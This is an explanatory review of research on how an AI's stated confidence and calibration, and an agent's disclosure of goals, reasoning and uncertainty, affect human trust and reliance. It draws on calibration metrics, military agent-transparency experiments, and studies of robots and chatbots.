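# How an AI's stated uncertainty affects human trust when the stated uncertainty is wrong

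## What it means for an AI to state its uncertainty, and to state it wrongly

An uncertainty disclosure is an AI system's statement or display of how likely it is to be wrong. It may be a percentage beside an answer, a phrase such as "I'm not sure", or a coloured bar. Designers add disclosures to help people decide when to follow the system and when to use their own judgement. A disclosure can itself be wrong, because a system may report more or less certainty than its results justify. Machine learning researchers study this problem by measuring how well the reported figures match results, while researchers in psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) measure how people respond to those figures.

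An AI's stated confidence is the probability it reports that an answer or a task is right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the AI is right. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and reports that it is 80% sure of each answer. It is calibrated if 80 answers are right, overconfident if 70 are, and underconfident if 90 are. Miscalibration covers both overconfidence and underconfidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025) report in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend towards overconfidence.

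Calibration in this sense is a property of many answers together, not of any single one. An answer given an 80% chance of being correct can turn out right or wrong, and either result is consistent with that figure. Checking calibration takes numbers, so verbal disclosures are harder to check. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used the labels high, medium and low in their experiment, and noted that earlier researchers had treated 75% as high confidence in one study and as medium in another. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, class hedging as a way of communicating, distinct from calibration. An assistant could put "probably" in front of every answer and still be right every time.

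### Measuring the mismatch

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as a condition that must hold at every level of confidence: among all answers with stated confidence p, the share of right answers is p. No finite set of answers can verify this for every possible p, so researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, usually in bands of equal width. For each group Bₘ they take the average stated confidence, conf(Bₘ), and the share of right answers, acc(Bₘ). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size, where n is the total number of answers:

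ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

In the case above, all 100 answers have the same stated confidence, so they fall into one group and the sum has a single term: (100/100) × |0.70 − 0.80| = 0.10. An assistant that said 80% and got 90 right would also have an ECE of 0.10, because the formula uses the absolute size of the gap and doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose an assistant reports 90% confidence on 50 answers and gets 40 right, and reports 50% confidence on another 50 and gets 30 right. It is overconfident by ten points in the first group and underconfident by ten points in the second, so its ECE is 0.10. If all 100 answers are put into one group, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, and the ECE is zero. Some experiments on people use this coarser test. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024),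 in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, counted an AI as well-calibrated when its average stated confidence equalled its accuracy, a condition this assistant would meet.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose two assistants, Flat and Split, each get 70 of 100 answers right. Flat reports 70% confidence every time. Split reports 90% on half of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% on the other half, of which 25 are right. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but only Split's figures help a user decide which answers to doubt, because 25 of its 30 errors are among the answers it rated at 50%.

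The difference matters to a user who can also answer the questions. Suppose she is right 60% of the time on her own, on either half of the questions. With Flat, she does best to follow every answer, and gets 70 right. With Split, she can follow the 90% answers (45 right) and answer the other 50 herself (30 right), for a total of 75. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) derives the general rule that a user should accept the AI's advice when its chance of being right, given its stated confidence, is at least as high as her own. With Flat, following this rule means making the same choice on every question.

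Unlike Flat, Split has discrimination, meaning that its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of confidence. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Flat's answers all tie, so its AUC is 0.50, the value for pure chance. Split's is about 0.74. Real AIs can resemble Flat. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on some of its datasets the AI's confidence on right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, and points out that this can happen even when average calibration is good.

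The opposite combination, perfect discrimination with poor calibration, is also possible. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The AUC is 1, but if 70 of 100 answers are right, the ECE is about 0.30. A user who took the figures at face value would accept every wrong answer, but would accept none after working out that 99% means "wrong".

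*Learning to Trust* (2026) examines this possibility in an experiment. Its AI was right half the time in all four groups of participants, and an ideal observer could use its confidence scores to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. The groups differed in how the scores related to correctness. In one group, the AI gave low confidence to right answers and high confidence to wrong ones. Those scores were just as informative, but participants had to learn to read them in reverse.

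Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. A developer can often correct it after training by rescaling the scores, for example by turning every 80% into 70%. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change the AUC. Li and Steyvers note that improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training.

An experiment with 110 participants tested how valuable discrimination is to people. Each participant worked with one of five simulated assistants for 100 rounds. In each round, participants watched a three-second animation of moving dots in four colours, judged which colour was the most common, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise their judgement. They were then shown the correct answer.

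| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination (AUC) | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

People ended up about as accurate as the AI when its confidence was uninformative. They did far better than either people or the AI alone when its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones nearly perfectly, even if the AI was right only 55% of the time. Two features of the design limit the result. First, participants learned the correct answer after every round, so they could find out how informative the scores were, and users outside a laboratory seldom get that feedback. Second, accuracy stayed fixed across the first four assistants, but calibration probably did not. If an assistant's scores vary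 while its AUC is 0.50, it is right equally often at every score, so most of the scores must misstate its accuracy.

Discrimination is also hard to compare across AIs. Servajean and Servajean point out that an AI's skill at the task limits how much information there is for judging its own answers, so a higher AUC may reflect only greater skill. They recommend a measure from psychology called meta-d′, which is the level of task skill an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the AI's actual skill, d′, gives the share of the available information that the ratings use, which usually doesn't exceed 1. Experimenters who script an AI's answers can avoid the problem by holding its accuracy constant.

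### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and most later work uses this definition. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as adopting the AI's advice or leaving its work unchecked, and researchers measure it by observing people's choices. When the task is to estimate a quantity, they can record how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's.

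Many studies use "trust" to mean both trust and reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. Lai and Tan asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine, defined trust as the share of machine predictions that people followed, and found that explanations increased it. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm had decided university admissions, measured trust with a survey, and found that explanations made no difference. These results need not conflict, because Lai and Tan measured reliance while Cheng and colleagues measured trust.

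People's trust in a system does not always match their reliance on it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect reliance, and people may have to depend on a system they do not much trust. Unlike questionnaires, records of real conversations show what users do but not what they believe. Biswas and Lin classified users' replies to AI answers in 489,283 exchanges, which showed whether a user accepted, checked or challenged an answer.

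Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Some authors call these misuse and disuse, terms that Lee and See apply to automation in general. In the opening case, where 70 of the assistant's 100 answers are right, a person who accepts every answer over-relies 30 times, while one who rejects every answer under-relies 70 times and never over-relies. If a study reports only over-reliance, readers can therefore mistake general suspicion for good judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found over-reliance reported in 13 and under-reliance in 8.

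Even these counts can mislead. The simplest scoring method records over-reliance when a person starts with a wrong answer, the AI gives the same answer, and the person keeps it, even though the advice changed nothing. About half of the experiments in the review use a stricter method. They collect an answer before showing the advice, then look at cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right, or the reverse. Raees and Papangelis also conclude that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate. People can rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

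### Three questions about a disclosure

How people respond to an AI that misstates its confidence may depend on whether it states any confidence at all, what level it states, and whether that level is accurate. An experiment with six groups could separate these three effects. The AI would be right 70% of the time for three groups and 80% of the time for the other three. In each set of three, one group would see no confidence level, one would see 70%, and one would see 80%.

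| | States nothing | States 70% | States 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70 times in 100 | Silent | True | Overconfident |
| Right 80 times in 100 | Silent | Underconfident | True |

To measure the effect of disclosing confidence, researchers compare people who see only an AI's answers with people who see the same answers and a stated confidence. The finding holds for the confidence level they chose but may not hold for others, since stating 70% might reduce trust where stating 95% would increase it.

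A study can test the effect of the stated level by comparing groups that see different figures for the same answers, such as 70% and 80% in the top row. In that row, the groups might respond differently because the 80% is higher or because it is false. In the bottom row, the 80% is true. If people follow the AI more at 80% in both rows, the higher level explains the difference.

Researchers need both rows to measure the effect of whether the statement is true. They can pool the two groups with true statements and compare them with the pooled overconfident and underconfident groups. Each pool has one group that sees 70% and one that sees 80%, and one AI of each accuracy, so the pools differ only in whether the stated figure matches the AI's results.

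An experiment that varies only whether an AI states its uncertainty cannot show whether the accuracy of that statement affects trust. Suppose trust rises when an AI that is right 70% of the time adds that it is 70% sure. Trust might have risen just as much if the AI had said 95%, but no participant saw that statement. Adding more participants would not help, because the experiment includes no comparison between accurate and inaccurate statements.

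Someone who sees "80% sure" on a single answer, with no record of the AI's earlier results, has the same information whether the figure is right or wrong, and so has no reason to react differently. Whether the figure is right does affect how often that reaction turns out well. It can also affect trust later, once the person has seen some of the AI's answers succeed or fail.

Few experiments separately vary whether an AI states its confidence, how high that confidence is, and whether it matches the AI's accuracy. Li and colleagues kept their AI at 70% accuracy and had it state an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80% to groups of 42 people each. Changing the stated confidence therefore also changed whether it was correct, and no group worked with an AI that stated no confidence. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research that did separate three influences on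 trust: the accuracy a model claims overall, the accuracy people observe, and the confidence stated for each prediction. The confidence stated for each prediction had the least effect.

Fregosi and colleagues judge calibration one answer at a time. Their simulated AI gave advice on 20 logic puzzles, and they call a piece of advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. That is closer to discrimination than to calibration as defined here, and they equate miscalibrated scores with poor metacognitive sensitivity. Every participant saw right and wrong advice at both high and low confidence, so the design separates confidence level from correctness. All the advice had a confidence label, so the study cannot show the effect of adding one.

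## What disclosing an agent's goals and uncertainty does to trust when accuracy stays the same

Much of the research on whether disclosure itself affects trust comes from military laboratories, because one operator may have to supervise several robots or unmanned vehicles. The experiments typically compare versions of one simulated agent that show the operator different amounts of information about its goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. The researchers call this information "agent transparency". If the agent makes the same number of mistakes in every version, accuracy cannot explain a difference in trust.

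### The three levels of agent transparency

Several of these experiments use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues introduced in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around them. Endsley's theory divides it into three stages: noticing things, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. A pilot might notice three enemy aircraft, work out their objective from their positions, and predict whether they will attack. The SAT model lists what an agent should show so that its operator can notice, understand and predict what the agent does.

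Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. One of the report's examples is a small robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers on foot. At this level, a soldier sees the robot's current goal, the steps it plans to take and how many it has completed. Another example is software that plans missions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. Its operator sees the plan's goal, each vehicle's role, the routes and the vehicles' condition.

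Level 2 adds the agent's reasons and the constraints it has taken into account. The robot's display places icons on a map, such as a warning where rough ground may make the robot overheat, or a green eye where nothing blocks its view. The planning software can draw vehicles more faintly if they are less suited to the mission, so an operator can see why it passed over the closest one.

Level 3 adds predictions, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of those predictions. The robot's display can show the robot's predicted fuel or battery use, with fainter symbols for less certain estimates. The planning software can give a plan's probability of success, or draw a wide margin around a route that a vehicle may not follow exactly. Because Level 3 includes both predictions and their uncertainty, an experiment that adds the whole level at once cannot separate their effects.

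The three levels are different kinds of information, and an operator doesn't always need all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. They also concluded from earlier research that numerical probabilities confuse people, and recommended considering ranges or other alternatives. The experiments described below mostly showed uncertainty as faded symbols or short sentences, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated those displays were.

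Chen and colleagues expected trust to fall if the extra information revealed an unreliable agent, so the SAT model does not predict that transparency will raise trust. They wanted trust to match reliability, with low trust in an unreliable agent, moderate trust in a somewhat unreliable one, and high trust in a perfect one. By that standard, a rise in trust is an improvement only if people previously trusted the agent too little.

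### A planning agent that was wrong in three missions out of eight

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) held an agent's accuracy constant while changing what it disclosed. Each participant played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup, and the participant chose between them. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions, each with a different level of transparency. The agent's recommendation was wrong three times in every block because of outside information such as the commander's intent.

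At the lowest level, participants saw only the plans. The middle level added the agent's reasoning, using text and a wheel-shaped chart to show how factors such as speed and coverage affected the recommendation. The highest level also showed uncertainty, by making parts of the chart and some vehicle icons transparent and by adding text, such as a statement that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

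*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research organisation, gives participants' results at the two higher levels and the gain from each addition. The results at the lowest level can be calculated by subtraction.

| What the agent disclosed | Participants accepted a right recommendation | Participants rejected a wrong recommendation |
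|---|---|---|
| Plans | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Disclosing the agent's reasoning helped people accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. Disclosing its uncertainty also helped them reject wrong recommendations, but the further two-point gain in accepting right ones was not statistically significant. Participants did not reject more of the right recommendations, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

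The rates also imply that people followed the agent about equally often at every level, in roughly five of the eight missions, but got better at choosing when to follow it. They decided correctly about 68% of the time with the plans alone and 86% of the time with all three kinds of information. Always following the agent would have been correct 62.5% of the time.

Trust also rose with transparency, but the evidence for this is narrower than the evidence on decisions. The questionnaire asked separately about trust in four of the agent's functions, and the researchers analysed two of them. Trust in how the agent analysed information did not differ between transparency levels. Trust in how it suggested or made decisions was higher at the highest level than at the lowest, but the middle level did not differ significantly from either.

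The experiment still shows that trust can rise when an agent's accuracy stays the same. It also shows that trust can rise without more reliance, since people followed the agent about as often as before. But participants made more correct decisions with the fuller display, so the agent had become more useful to them without becoming more accurate, which could have made it seem better.

### Adding uncertainty on its own

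Mercado and colleagues showed uncertainty only together with reasoning, and none of their versions showed predictions without uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues separated these parts in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a study of the squad robot, known as the Autonomous Squad Member. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. Each participant used four versions of the display, in an order that varied from person to person.

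The simplest version showed the robot's surroundings, goal and resources. The second added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. The third added predictions of its future resource use and arrival time. The fourth added uncertainty. For example, a solid red block next to a faded one meant the robot was certain to use a small amount of a resource and might use a moderate amount. A large, faint area around a hazard symbol meant the hazard's exact location was uncertain.

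Trust was significantly higher with the third version than with the first two. Adding uncertainty lowered it slightly, but not significantly. To measure participants' understanding of the robot, the researchers paused the simulation and asked what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Predictions improved answers to the last two questions, but adding uncertainty did not improve them further.

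In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) reported an earlier experiment with the same robot, in which they assigned 45 students to three separate groups of 15. The first group saw the robot's current status. The second also saw hazards and favourable areas that explained its situation, and the third saw all of this plus predictions and uncertainty. The students completed an 11-item trust questionnaire, with a maximum score of 77, before and after using the display.

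| Display | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Status and reasoning | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Status, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 |

Trust rose only in the group that saw reasoning without predictions or uncertainty. That group and the one that saw the fuller display finished at almost the same level and differed mainly in their starting scores, so the result is weak evidence that the fuller display did harm. The changes in trust differed significantly across the three groups overall (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly from each other. On a second trust questionnaire, also completed before and after, the changes did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.68).

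Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment on the planning agent with a redesigned interface. Every version showed the agent's plans and reasoning. The second version added predictions, and the third added both predictions and uncertainty. The uncertainty message identified something uncertain and gave the agent's assumption about it. For a search mission, the message might say that the length of the search was uncertain and that the agent assumed it would be quick.

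Participants made their best decisions with the uncertainty message, but they took longer to decide as the amount of information increased. They also rated the version with uncertainty least usable and the version with predictions most usable. Bhaskara cautions that the first published account gave no statistics for the usability ratings, so the drop may be due to chance. According to the 2018 account, trust in the agent's ability to analyse information rose at the higher levels. Mercado and colleagues had found no change on that measure but a rise in trust in the agent's decisions.

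In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) summarise two experiments. They report that trust increased with transparency up to a point, but did not increase further when the agent also disclosed its uncertainty. Selkowitz and Stowers co-wrote the paper, so it may describe the same experiments and should not count as independent confirmation.

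### Which kind of information raises trust?

Bhaskara's review compared five studies and found no agreement on how much information an agent should disclose or what kind. According to its summary, Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose when the agent disclosed its uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues found that trust rose when the agent disclosed its predictions, but that this increase disappeared when the agent also disclosed its uncertainty.

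The two experiments conflict less in the same review's detailed results. Neither found a significant difference in trust between the display with uncertainty and the display just below it. In the first, trust was significantly higher with uncertainty than with the plans alone, but no other comparison with the uncertainty display was significant. In the second, trust with uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust with any other version. Disclosing uncertainty may have little effect on trust by itself, but these results don't rule out a small effect in either direction.

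Researchers added information to the displays in layers, which makes the question harder to answer. Nobody saw uncertainty without also seeing the agent's reasoning. Even the simplest displays showed the agent's plan, recommendation or status, so the experiments cannot measure how much trust comes from disclosing goals. Each new layer also put more on the screen, so an apparent effect of showing uncertainty could come from the added clutter. Response times in the experiment by Stowers and colleagues fit this possibility. So does a study by Helldin and colleagues, in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved trust and target identification but slowed decisions and increased workload.

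Another study in Bhaskara's review shows why higher trust is not necessarily a good result. Wright and colleagues asked participants to guide a convoy with the help of RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes. One version gave only the recommendation. A second added a reason, such as dense fog. A third also gave the age of the report behind that reason, such as one hour. None stated any uncertainty, although the age of a report could make people wonder whether it was still true.

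When participants knew little about the alternative route, they accepted the fewest wrong recommendations if RoboLeader gave a reason without the age of the report. Adding the age removed the benefit. Yet the group that performed best trusted RoboLeader least, and the group that also saw the age of the report trusted it most. The evidence for this difference in trust was weak, since an overall comparison of the three groups found no difference and only a test for a curved trend was significant (p = 0.046). The group that performed best also gave the lowest usability ratings.

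In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes. RoboLeader's reasons seemed to hurt the performance of people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency, and did not clearly help anyone else. Other research has found no effect on trust, including an experiment by Kellij and Kerstholt that the next section describes.

### Varying the agent's results as well

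Because these experiments hold accuracy constant, they can't show how large the effect of disclosure on trust is compared with the effect of accuracy. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, varied both transparency and reliability. Each participant watched the squad robot in all four combinations of two transparency levels and two reliability levels, while also searching the environment for targets.

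The robot's reliability affected people's trust and their perceptions of it. The researchers concluded that reliability may influence those perceptions more strongly than transparency does. The robot's errors had a lasting effect on how reliable people expected it to be. Neither reliability nor transparency affected situation awareness, workload or success in finding targets. Disclosure may change trust when accuracy is constant, as in the earlier findings, but people who see an agent fail seem to give more weight to its failures than to what it discloses.

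Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, varied whether a robot explained itself and whether its mission succeeded. In a virtual military mission, 82 participants followed a four-legged robot toward a site where a helicopter would drop supplies. The robot took the agreed route across a bridge in a training mission, but left that route without warning in the main mission. For half of the participants, the robot announced its movements throughout both missions and explained the change by saying it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. For the others, it never spoke.

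At the end, half of the participants read on the screen that the riverbed was dry and the team had arrived two minutes early. The other half read that the riverbed had not dried up completely, quicksand had blocked the way, and the mission had failed. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7 four times during the mission.

Participants lost trust in the silent robot when it changed course, but not in the robot that explained itself. The gap was 1.2 points immediately after the change and 0.8 points after participants learned the outcome. At the end, trust was 1.6 points higher after a success than after a failure, and the researchers found no significant difference in trust between a silent robot that had succeeded and one that had explained itself but failed.

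This experiment comes close to varying whether a disclosure is true. When the mission succeeded, the robot's stated reason for changing course was correct. When it failed, the reason was at least partly false. The silent robot serves as a comparison because it gave no reason that a failed mission could prove wrong. If the false explanation had reduced trust beyond the effect of the failure itself, the outcome should have affected trust in the talking robot more than trust in the silent one. The results showed no sign of this (p = 0.45).

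That result is weak evidence that false explanations do no harm. Each of the four groups had only 20 or 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Two effects could also have cancelled out. People may have forgiven the failure more easily because they understood the decision, as the researchers had predicted, but trusted the robot less because its reason was wrong. The robot also expressed no doubt about its reason, so the result is little evidence of how an incorrect statement of uncertainty affects trust.

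### Have these agents earned the extra trust?

To explain the rise in trust, the 2018 account of the SAT research suggests that an agent that reveals when it is uncertain can lead people to trust its ability to recognise its own limits, even if it is not very reliable. The extra trust would then be reasonable, because such an agent is more useful than an equally accurate one that gives no warning, as Split was more useful than Flat.

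Participants' decisions in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues support part of this reading. Those who saw the agent's uncertainty rejected more of its wrong recommendations without rejecting more of its right ones. A display that only looked more impressive would not have had that effect. But the better decisions don't show why trust rose. People might have trusted the agent more because it disclosed its limits, because they were doing better at the task, or because they liked the display.

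The other trust results fit less well with the favourable reading that people trust an agent for disclosing its limits. Trust did not rise when Selkowitz and colleagues added uncertainty to the robot's display. With RoboLeader, trust was lowest among the people who were best at catching its mistakes. In the RoboLeader experiment and the one by Mercado and colleagues, trust and usability ratings rose or fell together, which suggests that a trust questionnaire may partly measure how pleasant or easy to use people find an interface.

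In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, the robot's announcements made no significant difference to trust during training, when it did what participants expected. They did make a difference when the robot did something surprising and gave a reason. Participants were therefore responding to more than the fact that the robot talked. They may have valued the content of the explanation, or they may have found any plausible reason reassuring.

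None of these experiments varied whether the stated uncertainty was true, so they cannot show which of these readings is right, or whether accurate uncertainty raises trust and misplaced uncertainty lowers it. Mercado and colleagues kept the information behind the agent's recommendations completely accurate. Selkowitz, Stowers and Boyce and their colleagues compared displays with and without uncertainty. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani varied the robot's reliability and transparency, but neither RoboLeader nor the robot in the supply mission expressed uncertainty.

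A modified version of Mercado and colleagues' experiment could test this. The agent would still be wrong in three missions out of eight, and participants would learn after each mission which plan had been right. One group would see warnings of uncertainty on the three missions where the agent was wrong, another would see them on three missions where it was right, and a third would see none. If the warnings raised trust equally in the first two groups, people would be responding to the agent's expression of doubt, whether or not it matched the agent's errors. If they raised trust only in the first group, people would be responding to that match.

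Liu (2021) made a related comparison between real explanations, empty explanations and no explanation. An empty explanation has the form of a reason but adds no information. For example, the robot on the supply mission could have said it was changing course because it had selected a different route. A group that heard this message would show whether participants had responded to the content of the robot's reason or merely to being given one.

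## Whether disclosure makes an agent seem more human and more intelligent

Disclosure might raise trust by making an agent seem more human. An agent that mentions its goals and doubts appears to monitor its own thinking, an ability psychologists call metacognition. People normally hear only other people talk this way, so they may infer that the agent has something like a human mind and trust it more, as they would trust a thoughtful colleague more than a machine.

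Some evidence suggests that people infer a mind from signs of self-monitoring. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), people rated how conscious an AI seemed from its text, and passages in which it reflected on its own thinking significantly affected their ratings. A review, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase that makes an AI seem more conscious. An impersonal phrase such as "it's not clear" may work differently (see the next section). But an AI can seem conscious without seeming intelligent or trustworthy, and most researchers have studied whether people infer a mind separately from how that inference affects trust.

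### The Godspeed questionnaire

Researchers who study robots often measure these impressions with the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. People rate where the robot falls between each of 24 pairs of opposites, on a scale from 1 to 5, and researchers average the answers into five scores.

| Score | Number of pairs | Sample pair |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 5 | Machinelike – humanlike |
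| Animacy | 6 | Dead – alive |
| Likeability | 5 | Unfriendly – friendly |
| Perceived intelligence | 5 | Incompetent – competent |
| Perceived safety | 3 | Anxious – relaxed |

The human-likeness and animacy scores overlap because both include the pair "artificial – lifelike". Perceived intelligence includes competence and responsibility, which are also reasons to trust someone. People rate perceived safety by reporting their own feelings, so a stressful task could affect the score whatever the agent does. Some pairs, such as "moving rigidly – moving elegantly", describe a body and mean little for a chatbot. A person can also rate a robot as fairly humanlike without believing that it has a mind.

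### A robot that talks to itself

*Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people see a robot differently if it voices its reasoning. Each participant set a virtual table on a tablet with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper spoke to participants in both groups in short, formal sentences, but in the experimental group it also talked to itself. If a participant asked it to put the knife on the wrong side of the plate, Pepper wondered aloud whether the person was testing it or didn't know the rule. It then asked whether they really wanted to break the rule. If they said yes, it said to itself that it didn't want to disappoint them.

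The final sample had 33 people in the experimental group and 18 in the control group. They answered the questionnaires before and after the session, 15 days apart. None of them had met a robot in person before, so their first answers reflected their expectations.

| | Self-talk: before | Self-talk: after | Control: before | Control: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–100) | 65.6 | 74.5 | 67.8 | 76.4 |
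| Human-likeness (1–5) | 2.67 | 3.28 | 2.78 | 2.98 |
| Animacy (1–5) | 3.20 | 3.76 | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.07 | 4.29 | 4.03 | 4.10 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 3.89 | 4.18 | 4.16 | 4.02 |
| Perceived safety (1–5) | 3.91 | 3.97 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

Trust rose by almost nine points in both groups. Ratings of Pepper's animacy and intelligence rose significantly more in the group that heard its self-talk (p = 0.02 and p = 0.04). Ratings of its human-likeness also rose more in that group, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The self-talk may therefore have made Pepper seem livelier and more intelligent, but there is no sign that it increased trust.

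The researchers changed their conclusion about trust after adding a control group. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2021) was a preliminary report on the experimental group alone, because the pandemic had delayed recruitment of the control group. Trust rose after the session, and the researchers suggested that the robot's self-talk was responsible. The later comparison showed that trust rose just as much without the self-talk, perhaps because meeting a robot for the first time was enough to raise it.

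Comparison with the control group doesn't reveal which part of the self-talk affected the other ratings. Pepper said more in the experimental group, and the extra speech was informal and sometimes sarcastic. It also came with a different voice effect and rainbow-coloured lights. Any of these could make a robot seem livelier. A better control would be a robot that chatted to itself with the same voice and lights, but about something unrelated to its reasoning.

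The groups also differed in other ways. Many people dropped out of the control group after the first questionnaire, and those who remained were younger on average and mostly men. They had rated the agent as more animate and intelligent at the start, so their ratings had less room to rise. The researchers tested six outcomes, and neither significant result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

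The doubts Pepper voiced were mostly about what the person wanted. Its program contained the etiquette rules, and it did not indicate how likely it was to be wrong. The experiment is therefore a better test of the effect of voicing thoughts than of stating uncertainty.

### A chatbot that marks uncertain information

Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in the preprint *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, varied human-like language and information about reliability separately. They analysed the answers of 606 Dutch-speaking adults, who each watched one of six versions of a video. The video, just under two minutes long, showed a first responder asking a chatbot about a building fire. Participants imagined being the responder and rated how likely they were to send in a team, wait for help or do nothing.

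The human-like chatbot used full sentences and remarks such as "Good question!" The machine-like version gave the same facts as notes, such as "Fire: Yes." For each style, one group received no information about reliability. A second group read beforehand that about 75% of the chatbot's information was certain and about 25% was uncertain. A third group read the same statement and also saw certain information highlighted in dark blue and uncertain information in light blue.

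The 75% was therefore the share of information classed as certain, not the chatbot's stated confidence in an answer. The statement came from the experimenters' instructions, and only the groups with colours saw a disclosure in the chatbot's own replies.

| Language and reliability information | Trust (1–7) | Human-likeness (1–5) | Animacy (1–5) | Likeability (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–5) | Perceived safety (1–5) |
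|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like, none | 4.97 | 3.13 | 3.21 | 3.45 | 3.74 | 2.01 |
| Human-like, statement | 4.73 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 3.32 | 3.57 | 2.13 |
| Human-like, statement and colours | 4.81 | 3.15 | 3.25 | 3.54 | 3.63 | 2.16 |
| Machine-like, none | 4.94 | 2.95 | 3.11 | 3.32 | 3.74 | 1.93 |
| Machine-like, statement | 4.71 | 2.79 | 2.96 | 3.35 | 3.58 | 2.04 |
| Machine-like, statement and colours | 4.77 | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 1.95 |

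Neither reliability information nor language style had a significant effect in the main analysis, which covered trust, the perceived severity of the fire and the three possible actions. For trust alone, the effect of reliability information fell just short of significance (p = 0.072). The reported F statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.044, but the group averages fit 0.072 better. In a comparison of individual conditions, people who received no information trusted the chatbot more than those who read only the statement, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.026).

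The information may have had little effect because many people missed it or already assumed something similar. Only 51% of those who were shown the statement, and 62% of those who were also shown the colours, later said they had received information about reliability. 16% of those who had received none said the same. In all six groups, the average estimate of the chatbot's reliability was between 68% and 73%. A statement that only 40% of the information was certain might have had a larger effect.

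The intelligence ratings suggest that disclosure does not make an agent seem smarter. They averaged 3.74 in both groups without reliability information and between 3.50 and 3.63 in the four groups with it. Kellij and Kerstholt did not report a test of this difference. If the groups were of similar size, the difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but it deserves less weight because it was noticed after the fact rather than predicted.

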